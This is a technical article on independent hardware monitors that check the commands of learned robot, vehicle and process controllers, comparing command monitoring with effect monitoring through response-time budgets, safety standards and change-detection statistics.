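# Independent hardware monitors for the outputs of learned control systems

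## What an output monitor is and where it sits in a control loop

An output monitor is a device that checks the commands an automatic controller sends to an actuator, such as a motor, valve or pump, and can block them. It sits close to the actuator. Each command is a value, such as a torque, a valve position or a dose. Engineers call the thing under control the plant, whether it is a robot arm, an aircraft or a patient's blood sugar. Output monitors are old, but interest in them has returned with learned controllers, whose mapping from sensor readings to commands comes from fitting data or from trial and error rather than being written by a programmer. Nobody can read such a mapping line by line and work out what it will do in every situation.

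The alternative to an output monitor is an effect monitor, which checks the state of the plant or the outcome of the task after the commands have acted. Examples include a temperature alarm on a chemical vessel and a camera that checks whether a robot has put a cup on the shelf. For an engineer who can afford only one good monitor, the choice depends on whether monitoring the commands detects trouble sooner, or more reliably, than monitoring their effects.

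### From sensor reading to finished task

A neural network can drive the elbow of a robot arm. The arm could be a Franka Research 3 and the network could run 50 times a second, as in *Tune to Learn* (Bronars, Park and Agrawal, 2026). Each time it runs, the network takes in the joint's angle and speed, perhaps with camera images, and outputs a number.

That number is usually not a torque. In the common arrangement, which *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) sets out, the network's output is a displacement from a reference posture. Adding the two gives a target angle, and a faster inner loop turns the target into a torque:

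torque = Kp × (target angle − measured angle) − Kd × measured speed

The joint behaves as if a spring and a damper connected it to the target. Two fixed numbers, called gains, set the stiffness (Kp) and the damping (Kd). If the inner loop runs 1,000 times a second, each output of the network is used in twenty torque calculations. These calculations can run on a different computer from the network. In *Racing a Wheeled Quadruped* (2026), the robot's onboard firmware does them.

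The next stage is a software limit, a few lines of code that clamp the torque to a maximum and cap how much it can change from one control step to the next. The motor drive, the last electronic stage, then switches its power transistors to send the required current through the motor windings, which produces the torque that accelerates the joint. An attempt to put the cup on the shelf takes thousands of these steps.

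A monitor can take its reading at any of these places, which are its possible measuring points.

| Measuring point | What the monitor reads | Kind of monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Network output | Target angle | Output |
| After the software limit | Torque command | Output |
| Last electronic stage | Switching signals to the transistors | Output |
| Motor | Current in the windings | Output |
| Joint | Angle and speed | Effect |
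| Task | Where the cup is, whether the grip holds | Effect |

Motor current counts as an output because it is the actuator's immediate response and changes before the arm has moved much. The boundary between the two kinds of monitor is where the plant begins, so it differs from machine to machine. In an airliner the plant is the aircraft, so the angle of the elevator on its tail is still an output, even though the elevator visibly moves. Either kind of monitor may need the sensor readings at the start of the chain to interpret its own measurements.

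Of the four output points, the target angle is the easiest to misinterpret. It works more like a request for force than a forecast of where the joint will go. If a joint is at rest and the target is 0.1 radians (about six degrees) away, the inner loop commands 10 newton-metres at a stiffness of 100 newton-metres per radian and 60 newton-metres at a stiffness of 600. In simulation, Bronars and colleagues recorded demonstrations as torques, then calculated the target angles that would reproduce them at each gain setting. The target angles differed between settings, but the arm's motion stayed nearly the same and success rates stayed above 90%. A device that checks target angles therefore also needs the gains and the present state of the joint.

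Having the network output torque directly removes that ambiguity but can introduce another if a later step adjusts the torque before it reaches the motor. In *Very High Frequency Interpolation for Direct Torque Control* (2025), a network output torques 200 times a second, and the robot vibrated too much for use on real hardware. Using a linear approximation of the network to correct the torque 40,000 times a second between those outputs solved the problem. However, a monitor that read only the network's own outputs would miss 199 of every 200 values sent to the motor.

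### Fault, hazard and accident

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a fault as the cause of an error, and an error as a part of the system's state that may lead it to fail. Many errors have no effect outside the system. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to an accident under some worst-case set of surrounding conditions. An accident is an event that harms someone or something.

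For the elbow, a loose connector on the angle sensor is a fault. The arm sweeping at full speed through a space where a person might stand is a hazard, even when the room is empty. If the arm hits someone, that is an accident. The *STPA Handbook*, a manual for the hazard analysis method that Thomas teaches, distinguishes hazards from accidents by what designers can control. The engineers of a nuclear plant can do something about a release of radioactive material but not about the wind. Similarly, a monitor can stop the arm but cannot clear people from the room.

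Faults and hazards also don't always occur together. A sensor that fails while the arm is parked with its brakes on endangers nobody. The *STPA Handbook* warns against searching only for broken parts, and gives an example of a hazard without a fault, in which an aircraft under full control flies into the ground. A monitor built to detect faults will therefore miss some cases that a monitor built to detect hazards would catch, and vice versa.

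*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) divides the states of a plant into operational states, mishap states and the hazardous states in between. It defines the safety margin as the shortest distance from the operational states to the mishap states. A monitor has to act within that margin. Physical distance alone does not measure the margin, because speed also matters. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer brake in time.

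Whether a command is dangerous depends on the state of the plant. A torque that holds a heavy tool steady will throw the arm upward if the tool drops out of the gripper. Hazard analysts call a command an unsafe control action if it leads to a hazard in the plant's present state, even though it may be harmless in another.

A neural network can issue bad commands for two reasons. The computer may malfunction, for example when a stray particle flips a bit in the memory that holds the network's weights, so that it no longer computes the function that training produced. Or the computer may compute that function correctly, but the function is wrong for the situation, perhaps because the cup a robot arm is lifting is heavier than any in the training data. The definitions of Avižienis and colleagues cover both, since a system can fail by violating its specification or because the specification did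 not describe the job properly. An inadequate specification is harder to identify in a learned controller, because a reward formula or a collection of demonstrations takes the place of a specification, and neither defines what the arm should do with an unfamiliar cup.

What a monitor must contain depends on whether it is meant to catch hardware faults or errors in the network itself. Two computers running the same network will disagree when one of them breaks, so comparing their outputs reveals the fault, but identifying the broken computer takes a third computer or a self-test. When the network itself is wrong, both computers will produce the same wrong output. Sha and colleagues noted that copying ordinary software onto several machines likewise gives no defence against errors in its design. To catch a network that works as trained and is still wrong, the monitor needs a standard from outside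 the network, such as a torque limit, a forbidden region or a physical model of the joint.

### One pattern under many names

The oldest form of the idea is the interlock, which prevents two states from occurring together. A lift's interlock stops it from moving while its doors are open and keeps the doors shut while it moves, whatever the controller requests. Early interlocks used bolts and levers. The Airbus A320, certified in 1988, applied a related idea with computers. *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001) describes flight control computers that each contain two physically separate channels, one that commands and one that monitors. If their results differ by more than a threshold for long enough, relays cut the computer off and another takes over. In 1995 Sha and colleagues presented the Simplex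 architecture, first intended to let working control and radar systems receive new software without a shutdown. The new controller runs while a simpler, proven one stands by, and a monitor switches to the simpler controller before the plant leaves the region it can handle. Runtime assurance is the broader term now common in aerospace for a verified monitor that supervises an unverified controller. The controller can be a person, as in May 2016, when an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before its automatic ground collision avoidance system rolled it level and pulled it up with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

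Hobbs and colleagues list many other names for an output monitor, including safety filtering, sandboxing and active safety, and note that engineers in different fields have reinvented the scheme independently. Reinforcement learning researchers call it a shield. In automated driving it is called commander/monitor or doer/checker. Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević, in *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, describe a commander that plans a path for the car and a monitor that forwards the path to the actuators only if it lies wholly within space the monitor has itself found to be free. In each case, a controller that has not been fully verified proposes a command, a simpler, verified device passes or blocks it, and the system has a safe fallback.

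The Airbus monitoring channel uses separately written software to compute its own output for comparison, while a Simplex monitor only checks whether the plant will remain recoverable and doesn't need to know the correct output. Two groups of programmers can each write a flight control law from the same requirements, but a network trained on demonstrations has no comparable requirements document. A second network trained separately might produce usefully different outputs, but it would be as hard to verify as the original. Designers therefore have reason to prefer a Simplex-style check for learned controllers.

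### Why learned controllers revive it

The small network in *Racing a Wheeled Quadruped* turns 53 input values into 16 outputs through layers of 512, 256 and 128 units. It has about 194,000 fitted parameters, none of which corresponds to a requirement that an assessor could check. Testing does not solve this problem, because commercial aviation allows its worst failures only about once in a billion flight hours, and a billion hours is 114,000 years. Researchers have proved properties of some networks, but Hobbs and colleagues judge that complexity often rules out rigorous guarantees about the controller itself.

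Engineers therefore have to verify the checker rather than the controller. This verification does not get harder as the controller grows, and they do not have to repeat it when the controller changes, which helps a team that retrains its network every month. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates this with sorting. A fast, unverified program sorts a list, and a quick pass checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow program that has been proved correct sorts the list instead. The combined system is provably correct however bad the fast program is.

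A monitor's guarantee depends on a model of the plant and no longer holds when the real machine differs too much from that model. Hobbs and colleagues add that designers still need some confidence in the controller, that the monitor adds parts that can themselves fail, and that a designer who could manage with a simple controller should use one without a monitor.

### Early commands and late effects

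Sorting also makes output checking look easier than it is in physical control, because a program can check that a list is in order before anyone uses it. A torque command has no equivalent property to check. Sha concedes that it may be impossible to determine whether a physical control command is correct, and proposes checking instead whether the resulting state would still be within the margin of stability. This leaves open where a separate device should take its reading, and there are two opposing intuitions about that.

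One reason to monitor commands is that they come before motion. An error inside the network can reach the arm only through a command, and the joint then takes time to respond, because torque has to build up speed before the angle can change. A monitor on the torque command could in principle act before the elbow has visibly moved. Airbus's engineers applied this reasoning to detect faults early in the elevators. Besides comparing each elevator's actual position with its intended one, they put sensors on the spools of the hydraulic valves that drive it, one stage earlier in the control chain.

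The opposing intuition is that only effects matter. A survey of learned robots by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (*Physical AI*, 2026) states that completing a physical task depends on what happens to objects and contacts, not on producing a plausible sequence of actions. Their example is a gripper that closes without securing the cup. Every command up to that moment may have been ordinary, and no torque limit would have caught the miss. Commands also look correct when a gearbox slips, because the fault is downstream of them. A monitor at the motor may also raise a false alarm when an arm jerks hard to catch a falling cup, even if the arm catches it.

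Each intuition is right for only some faults. How useful an early reading is also depends on how long it takes a bad command to lead to a dangerous state. That may be a fraction of a second for a fast robot arm, but it is far longer for a patient on an insulin pump.

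## Working out how fast the monitor must respond

A monitor prevents an accident only if the machine reaches a safe state before the hazard would have arisen. Six delays have to fit into that time:

sampling + detection + confirmation + signalling + cut-off + stopping < time to hazard

The time to hazard runs from the start of the fault to the dangerous state, assuming nothing intervenes. Sampling is the wait until the monitor's next reading, which is up to 1 millisecond for a device that reads 1,000 times a second and up to 20 milliseconds for one that reads 50 times. Detection is the time the monitor takes to compute that a reading is wrong. Confirmation is the time many monitors then spend waiting for more bad readings before they act. Signalling is the time the decision takes to reach a switch or valve, and cut-off is the time the switch or valve takes to operate. Stopping is whatever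 the machine does after that, such as an arm slowing to a standstill. Better electronics can shorten everything up to the cut-off, but stopping depends on mass, speed and brakes.

### The budget in the safety standards

Car makers and chemical plants both use this inequality, under different names. In cars, the time to hazard is called the fault-tolerant time interval. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines it as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event, according to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024). Texas Instruments (2023), in safety guidance for a family of its microcontrollers, divides the delays into the longest time a safety mechanism can take to detect a fault and the reaction time that follows. Their sum must fit within the interval. When switching off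 would be unsafe in a moving car, the whole handover to a backup must fit as well, as *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) specifies.

Process plants use the term process safety time, which comes from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines it in *Process Safety Time* as the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event, if the safety function does not act. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* treats the two terms as similar and gives the example of a motor that speeds up past its safe limit. Detecting the excess speed, removing the torque and stopping the motor must together take less than the process safety time.

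Engineers measure process safety time from different starting points. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, starts at the trip point, the reading at which the safety system is set to act, because the time of the original failure may be unknown. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), a refining trade publication, starts at the failure but splits the process safety time into the time before the plant reaches the trip point and the time after.

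This split matters when choosing between monitoring commands and monitoring effects. An output monitor that detects a bad valve command when the controller issues it can use both parts of the time, but a pressure switch can use only the second, because it cannot respond until the pressure reaches the trip point.

Even the start of a fault can be hard to define for a learned controller. If a network works as trained and its output is still wrong, the flaw has been there since training. It is sensible to start timing from the first unsafe control action.

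### Deriving the time to hazard

ISO 26262 requires engineers to identify the interval and divide it up, but *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) found very little guidance on how to do so. Simple mechanics often gives a usable first estimate, and *Leveraging Risk Tolerances and Simple Kinematics to Quantify Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2021) uses this method for commercial trucks.

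*Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) has the ingredients for a car steered by a neural network, where the hazard is leaving the lane. When the car is centred, there is 0.668 m between its side and the edge of the lane. A constant steering error turns the car at a constant rate, so its heading error grows in proportion to time and its sideways drift grows with the square of time:

drift = speed² × steering error × time² ÷ (2 × wheelbase)

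The paper uses this relation to find the largest steering error the car can absorb. Solving it for time instead gives the time to hazard:

time to hazard = √(2 × wheelbase × margin ÷ (speed² × steering error))

The steering error is in radians. An error of one degree at the front wheels brings a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 m, travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), to the edge of the lane in 0.98 seconds. At twice the speed it takes 0.49 seconds, although the model ignores tyre slip, which matters more as speed rises.

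The required response time also depends on where the engineer draws the line between safe and dangerous. *Investigating Functional Redundancies in the Context of Vehicle Automation* (2018), which simulates cars with degraded brakes, drives and steering, treats a sideways deviation of more than 0.3 m as intolerable on an inner-city road. With that margin, the same one-degree error at 54 km/h leaves 0.65 seconds instead of 0.98. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* describes this as a general weakness, because engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazard begins.

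Straightening the wheels at the edge of the lane would be too late, because by then the car is pointing five degrees off course and drifting sideways at 1.4 m/s. If a backup controller can steer back as hard as the fault steered away, removing the drift takes as long as the drift took to build up. By the inequality, the backup must then take over within 0.49 seconds, half the time to hazard. *Investigating Functional Redundancies* allows 0.2 seconds for detecting and isolating a fault, which would leave 0.29 seconds for everything else before the takeover, or about 0.04 seconds at 108 km/h.

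The inequality is stricter than necessary here. By the equations of motion, the backup can take over as late as 0.69 seconds at 54 km/h, because the car's drift slows during the recovery. If the time limit is too tight, an engineer can relax it somewhat by adding up distances instead of times.

### A person walking towards a robot

Machine safety engineers routinely work in distances. ISO 13855 is the standard for placing protective devices such as light curtains, which detect a person crossing a row of beams. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, give its formula:

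S = K × T + C

S is the minimum distance between the curtain and the hazard. K is an assumed approach speed, 1.6 m/s for a walking person and 2 m/s for a reaching hand. T is the total time from detection to standstill, and C allows for how far a body part can get through the curtain before the curtain detects it. At walking speed, every extra 100 milliseconds adds 0.16 m to S.

That formula assumes the hazard stays where it is. A robot keeps moving while it reacts and brakes, so the version for robots that share a space with people adds the distance the robot travels in that time. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that moves at 1 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². The system takes 0.2 seconds to react, and braking takes another half a second.

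| What uses up the distance | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person walking while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 m/s × 0.7 s | 1.12 m |
| Robot moving before it brakes | 1 m/s × 0.2 s | 0.20 m |
| Robot braking | (1 m/s)² ÷ (2 × 2 m/s²) | 0.25 m |
| Allowances for reach and measurement error | | 0.33 m |
| Total | | 1.90 m |

Each extra 100 milliseconds of reaction time adds 0.26 m to the required separation, because the person and the robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 m/s. Yang and colleagues then consider a workstation with only 1.5 m available, which is too little for this design. By their figures, either slowing the robot to 0.72 m/s or cutting the reaction time from 200 milliseconds to 46 would make the design acceptable there.

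The example is about detecting a person, but a monitor's delay enters the sum in the same place when the fault is a bad command. The delay can add more distance in this case, because a bad command may be speeding the robot up. Suppose the robot gains speed at 2 m/s² during an extra 100 milliseconds of delay. It then needs more distance and time to brake, and the person keeps walking during that time. With the other figures unchanged, the delay adds 0.54 m to the total, about twice as much as at constant speed. Early detection therefore helps most with faults that add energy to the machine.

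### What confirmation costs

Most monitors, including the Airbus flight control computers, wait for more than one bad reading before they act. If a check must fail n times in a row and readings are T apart, the alarm can come up to n × T after the fault begins. The first bad reading can take up to T to arrive, and the other n − 1 take T each.

For a monitor that reads motor current 1,000 times a second, waiting for three bad readings takes 3 milliseconds. A monitor that reads the network's own outputs can take far longer, because many large robot networks produce only 5 to 10 outputs a second, as Yang and colleagues note. At 5 a second, waiting for three bad outputs takes up to 600 milliseconds. In their example, that delay corresponds to 1.56 m of separation if the robot is already acting on those outputs.

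Designers accept the delay because confirmation can remove nearly all false trips. Suppose random noise pushes one reading in a thousand over the threshold. A monitor that took 1,000 readings a second and tripped on any single reading over the threshold would trip about once a second. If it required three such readings in a row, it would trip about once every 12 days.

That calculation assumes that the noise in each reading is independent of the noise in the last, which is often untrue of real disturbances. At 1,000 readings a second, an electrical glitch lasting 40 milliseconds spoils forty readings in a row. The monitor has to wait until the glitch would have passed, and sampling faster does not shorten the wait.

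Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, measured how much of the delay in detecting faults in a real system was spent confirming them. Their system uses two small computers that check each other, each running a neural network that detects people near a robot. When the researchers injected faults, the system detected a hang in the chip running the network in 2 milliseconds. A lost heartbeat, the regular signal each computer sends the other to show that it is working, took 52 milliseconds to detect, of which 50 were a deliberate wait to filter out noise. A sensor fault took 2,010 milliseconds, including a deliberate wait of 2,000.

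Two seconds is tolerable in that design because the other computer keeps monitoring. Analog Devices likewise says that in two-channel systems the interval between self-tests matters less when the second channel can still bring the machine to a safe state. Two seconds would be too long for a lone output monitor guarding an arm near people, since a person walks 3.2 m in that time.

### Why the worst case counts

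The budget should use the worst-case response time rather than the average, because early stops do not make up for a late one. Huang and colleagues timed 10,000 cycles of their person detector. In the simplest scene, with a single worker in clear view, a cycle took 35 milliseconds on average and 58 at worst.

Even 58 milliseconds is not a safe upper limit. Each cycle has three stages: capturing the image, running the network and processing the result. Their longest measured times were 25, 39 and 12 milliseconds, which add up to 76. The three stages never all ran at their slowest in the same cycle, but the 10,000 measured cycles cover only about six minutes of operation. Analog Devices advises adding up the guaranteed maximum time of every stage. It cites IEC 61784-3, a standard for safety communication over industrial networks, which allows measurements only as a check on whether a calculated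 worst case is plausible.

Slow cycles may also come at the most dangerous moments. When Huang and colleagues put two or more workers in view, the last stage took 6.6 milliseconds on average, up from 2.4.

Yang and colleagues warn that a 99th-percentile delay below the deadline is useful evidence of performance but does not guarantee that the system will always meet it. In a loop that runs 50 times a second, the remaining 1% is one cycle every two seconds. Where safety depends on a hard deadline, they ask for either a proven limit on the delay or an independent fallback that works in time even when the main controller is late.

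Responses also slow as equipment ages, because valves stick and deposits build up on sensors. Process engineers commonly allow for this by requiring the response to take less than half the process safety time. Dearden calculates that this leaves room for the response to slow by about 7% a year, compounded over ten years. A valve that closed in 5 seconds when new would take about 10 seconds after those ten years.

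Dearden considers the rule somewhat arbitrary, since it ignores both the type of equipment and how long it will be in service. A level sensor that switches off a pump's electrical supply will hardly slow down, while a valve handling a fluid that leaves deposits may slow considerably. Dearden suggests instead estimating the slowing of the sensor, the logic and the valve separately, then checking the estimates against response times measured in periodic tests.

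### What a faster monitor gains

How much a few milliseconds matter depends on the machine. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) and *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) give both reaction and stopping times for two industrial robot arms. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-2* (2008) includes sample requirements for process plants, reproduced from 2003 international guidance that has since been replaced. The table therefore includes both times that machines take and times that designers allow.

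| Machine | Time | What the time covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR10e robot arm | 4 ms, then 100 ms | Robot's reaction, then stopping | *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* |
| UR3 robot arm with cameras | 28 ms, then 400 ms | Average reaction, then stopping | *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* |
| Car with a degraded actuator | 200 ms | Assumed time to detect and isolate the fault | *Investigating Functional Redundancies in the Context of Vehicle Automation* |
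| Pressure vessel | 5 s | Closing a valve once pressure reaches 100 bar | Bureau of Indian Standards |
| Steam-heated process | 1 minute | Cutting the steam to under 10% of its flow | Bureau of Indian Standards |

A surgical robot may compute new motor commands every millisecond, while a wrong insulin dose can take hours to bring a patient's blood sugar to a dangerous level. When the time to hazard is minutes or hours, detecting a fault milliseconds sooner gains nothing, and the designer can use the spare time to confirm the fault and avoid false trips.

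Faster detection can also help little on a fast machine if stopping takes up most of the response time. The UR3 needs about 0.8 m of separation from a walking person. Cutting its 28-millisecond reaction time to zero would save only 6 cm, because the arm would still take 400 milliseconds to stop. The UR10e would save less than 3 cm out of 24 cm, excluding any allowance for the sensor that detects the person. The walking humanoid that Ding and colleagues studied has a worst-case response time of about 1.1 seconds, and nearly all of that is stopping time.

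In such cases, better brakes or a lower speed may achieve more than a better monitor. In Yang and colleagues' example, doubling the braking force would reduce the separation from 1.90 m to about 1.38 m, as would a monitor that reacted instantly.

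## Choosing where to measure: the command, the actuator or the effect

How much time a designer gains by monitoring commands depends on how long the plant takes to show that something is wrong. Take a carriage on a straight rail, standing still until a wrong command accelerates it at 2 m/s². A monitor that reads commands 1,000 times a second receives the wrong one within 1 millisecond. A monitor that reads position, and trips when the carriage is 5 cm from where it should be, has to wait for it to get there. Under constant acceleration,

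distance = acceleration × time² ÷ 2

so the wait is

time = √(2 × threshold ÷ acceleration)

which comes to 0.22 seconds. By then the carriage is moving at 0.45 m/s. If it brakes as hard as it accelerated, it needs another 5 cm to stop. A speed monitor does better than a position monitor, because speed grows in proportion to time while distance grows with its square.

| Monitor reads | Trips at | Detection delay | Total travel before standstill |
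|---|---|---|---|
| Command | First wrong value | 1 ms | 0.002 mm |
| Speed | 0.1 m/s | 50 ms | 5 mm |
| Position | 5 cm | 224 ms | 10 cm |

These distances leave out every delay between detection and braking. If signalling and cut-off take 20 milliseconds, the carriage travels about 1 mm with the command monitor, 1 cm with the speed monitor and 12 cm with the position monitor.

Tightening the position threshold a hundredfold, from 5 cm to 0.5 mm, makes detection only ten times faster, and ordinary vibration may move the carriage 0.5 mm. A fault that accelerates the carriage harder trips the position monitor sooner, but the carriage is moving faster by then. At 20 m/s², it crosses the 5 cm threshold after 71 milliseconds, moving at 1.4 m/s, and brakes that decelerate it at only 2 m/s² need another half a metre to stop it.

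The command monitor has a head start only if it can recognise a wrong command from a single reading. That is easy if the command is for 20 m/s² and the carriage never needs more than 3 m/s². But a wrong command for 2 m/s² may look the same as a routine one.

### Collecting evidence over many readings

When a single reading is inconclusive, the monitor has to combine evidence from several, which takes time. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes an early example from manufacturing. Shewhart's control chart raised an alarm when a single measurement fell outside set limits. It was simple but slow to detect small changes, so Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive measurements.

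Page's method is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM. It gives each reading a score, which is the natural logarithm of how many times more probable that reading is with the fault than without it. Readings typical of the fault score above zero, and readings typical of normal operation score below. The monitor keeps a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + score)

It raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Without the floor at zero, the total would fall far below zero during a long healthy period, and would have to climb back before a later fault could trigger the alarm.

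Setting the threshold to the logarithm of the required mean time between false alarms, counted in samples, keeps false alarms at least that rare. Once a fault begins, the total climbs by a certain average amount with each reading. That amount is the information per sample, and dividing the threshold by it gives the approximate delay:

delay in samples ≈ ln(mean samples between false alarms) ÷ information per sample

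The approximation improves as false alarms get rarer, and in the limit no test with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case average delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to errors in text from language models, gives the intuition: the permitted false-alarm rate determines how much evidence a test must collect, and each reading supplies only a limited amount.

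If readings follow a bell curve, a fault that shifts their average by k standard deviations provides an average of k² ÷ 2 nats of evidence per sample. For one false alarm per million samples, the detection delay is roughly the natural logarithm of a million, 13.8, divided by that figure. A shift of one standard deviation therefore takes about 28 samples to detect, and a shift of three standard deviations takes about 3 samples. A limit on single readings with the same false-alarm rate would need about 11,000 samples for the smaller shift and 25 for the larger.

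At 1,000 samples a second, one false alarm per million samples means one about every 17 minutes. Detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, so making them much rarer adds little delay. Allowing only one a year raises the delays to about 48 and 5 samples.

The formula assumes that each reading adds new evidence. Reading the same network output again adds none, so a network that runs 5 times a second needs over 5 seconds to supply 28 readings, however fast the monitor samples. Successive outputs also tend to be similar, which lengthens the delay. A position sensor may therefore supply evidence faster than the commands do, even though it measures a later stage.

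CUSUM also needs a description of the fault, and nobody has one for a mistake that a learned controller has not yet made. Engineers can estimate the normal spread of commands from records. For the faulty spread, Veeravalli and Banerjee describe tests that consider a family of faults, such as shifts of any size, and score the readings against the one that fits best. When false alarms are rare, these tests are nearly as fast as one designed for the exact fault. However, unlike CUSUM, they have to store past readings, and they may miss faults outside the family.

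A cruder version needs no description of the fault at all. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems*, apply it to residuals, the differences between measured values and the values a model predicts:

new total = max(0, old total + size of residual − allowance)

The allowance is larger than the average residual in normal operation, so the total stays near zero until something changes. Each step takes a few additions and comparisons, which suits a small, separate device.

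### When a wrong command looks normal

If wrong commands have exactly the same statistical distribution as normal ones, the samples contain no information for telling them apart, and the detection delay is infinite. The monitor trips only by chance, and moving it closer to the motor does not help.

An attacker who knows a monitor's false-alarm limit can delay detection by keeping the disturbance correspondingly small. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) prove in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* that the detection delay can then grow in proportion to the time between false alarms, instead of with its logarithm. A monitor set for one false alarm a year could take a large part of a year, or longer, to catch such an attacker.

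A learned controller can produce commands like these without any attacker. A network that has learned to imitate demonstrations tends to output commands like the ones demonstrated, even in situations where they are wrong. For example, an arm that has learned to swing quickly across a bench might do so when someone is leaning over it. Every torque would be ordinary, so a monitor that reads only torques could not detect the danger. A check that also takes the plant's surroundings into account could recover some of the missing information.

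Many faults are neither obvious nor undetectable, and an effect monitor detects some of them sooner than a command monitor does. Suppose the carriage has to hold its position on a shaking machine. Its controller issues 50 independent corrections a second, with a standard deviation of 2 m/s². They cancel the shaking, so the carriage hardly moves. A fault then adds a constant acceleration to every correction. The table compares a CUSUM test on the commands, set for one false alarm per million commands, with the 5 cm position threshold.

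| Acceleration the fault adds | Delay, CUSUM on commands | Delay, position monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 2.2 s | 0.32 s |
| 2 m/s² | 0.55 s | 0.22 s |
| 4 m/s² | 0.14 s | 0.16 s |
| 6 m/s² | 0.06 s | 0.13 s |

The command monitor is faster only when the fault adds more than about 3.7 m/s². Even this advantage is overstated, because the calculation assumes that the monitor's designer knew the size of the fault in advance.

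### What favours effect monitors

The position monitor does well on the shaking machine because the carriage's position contains almost none of the shaking that the commands have to cancel. Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026), in *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, found a similar difference in recordings from a human-operated surgical robot. They added artificial errors to the commands and, separately, to the reported joint positions, then measured the smallest error that a detector could reliably rank above clean data.

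| Added error | Smallest detectable in commands | Smallest detectable in positions |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | 0.039° | 0.019° |
| Slow ramp | None at any size tried | 0.174° |
| Random noise | None at any size tried | 0.004° |

Tremor in the operator's hand hides noise added to the commands, and a slow drift in the commands looks like a change of posture. The robot's inner loop smooths out the tremor before it reaches the joints, because the loop takes 9 to 26 milliseconds to carry out most of a commanded jump. A learned controller has no hand tremor, so the difference between measuring its commands and measuring the joints may be smaller.

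Ranking errors above clean data is also far from enough for a usable alarm. The detector makes nearly 16,000 decisions in an hour of surgery, so even a tiny false-positive rate produces many false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues set a limit on false alarms, they found no workable threshold for any of the three kinds of error, even in the position data.

Effect monitors also have the advantage of needing no model of the right command. A pressure limit on a vessel stays the same whatever controls the valve. Hobbs and colleagues describe the collision avoidance system that saved the unconscious F-16 pilot. The system did not have to detect that the pilot had passed out or predict what a conscious pilot would have done with the stick, but it did need a model of the aircraft to calculate how late it could start the pull-up.

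Effect monitors can also catch failures that happen after the command, although sometimes very late. An insulin pump may receive the right command and run correctly while a dislodged or leaking catheter keeps the insulin from the patient. Howsmon, Cameron and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation*, looked for such failures in blood sugar readings from clinical studies. Their method, which resembles CUSUM, compares a patient's average blood sugar over the last hour with the average over the last day, adds up the excess, and resets the total to zero when the hourly average drops below the daily one. The alarm also requires that blood sugar is rising and that the pump has recently delivered much more insulin than usual for that patient, because this combination suggests that the insulin is not getting through.

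In three groups of patients, the method detected 71% to 73% of failures and raised a false alarm about once every three and a half days. The median detection delay was 210 to 280 minutes, measured from the researchers' estimate of when each failure began. Some missed failures might have triggered an alarm later if clinical staff had not stepped in first.

Monitoring effects can lead to false alarms like these because many causes can have the same effect. Among patients who recorded their meals, 80% of false alarms came within two hours of eating. A meal with too little insulin raises blood sugar much as a leaking catheter does.

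Modern pumps can monitor the back-pressure in the catheter, which might reveal the failure sooner than blood sugar does. However, many failures do not trigger the pressure alarm, according to *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas*. A leak does not raise the pressure, and a blockage raises it only slowly when the pump delivers very little insulin. In tests for *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Current Tubeless Pumps*, one pump gave no blockage alarm at 0.1 units of insulin an hour. For some of these failures, blood sugar is the only signal available, although it is slow.

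### When the commands are correct

Urbina and colleagues used a water treatment testbed to show how a broken actuator appears to a monitor. The testbed's controller switches an acid pump on when the water's pH rises above 7.05 and off when it falls below 6.95. They made the pump ignore the off command but report that it had stopped. The commands were correct and the pump's reports agreed with them, but acid kept flowing into the water. A pH below 5 would have damaged the plant's filter membranes.

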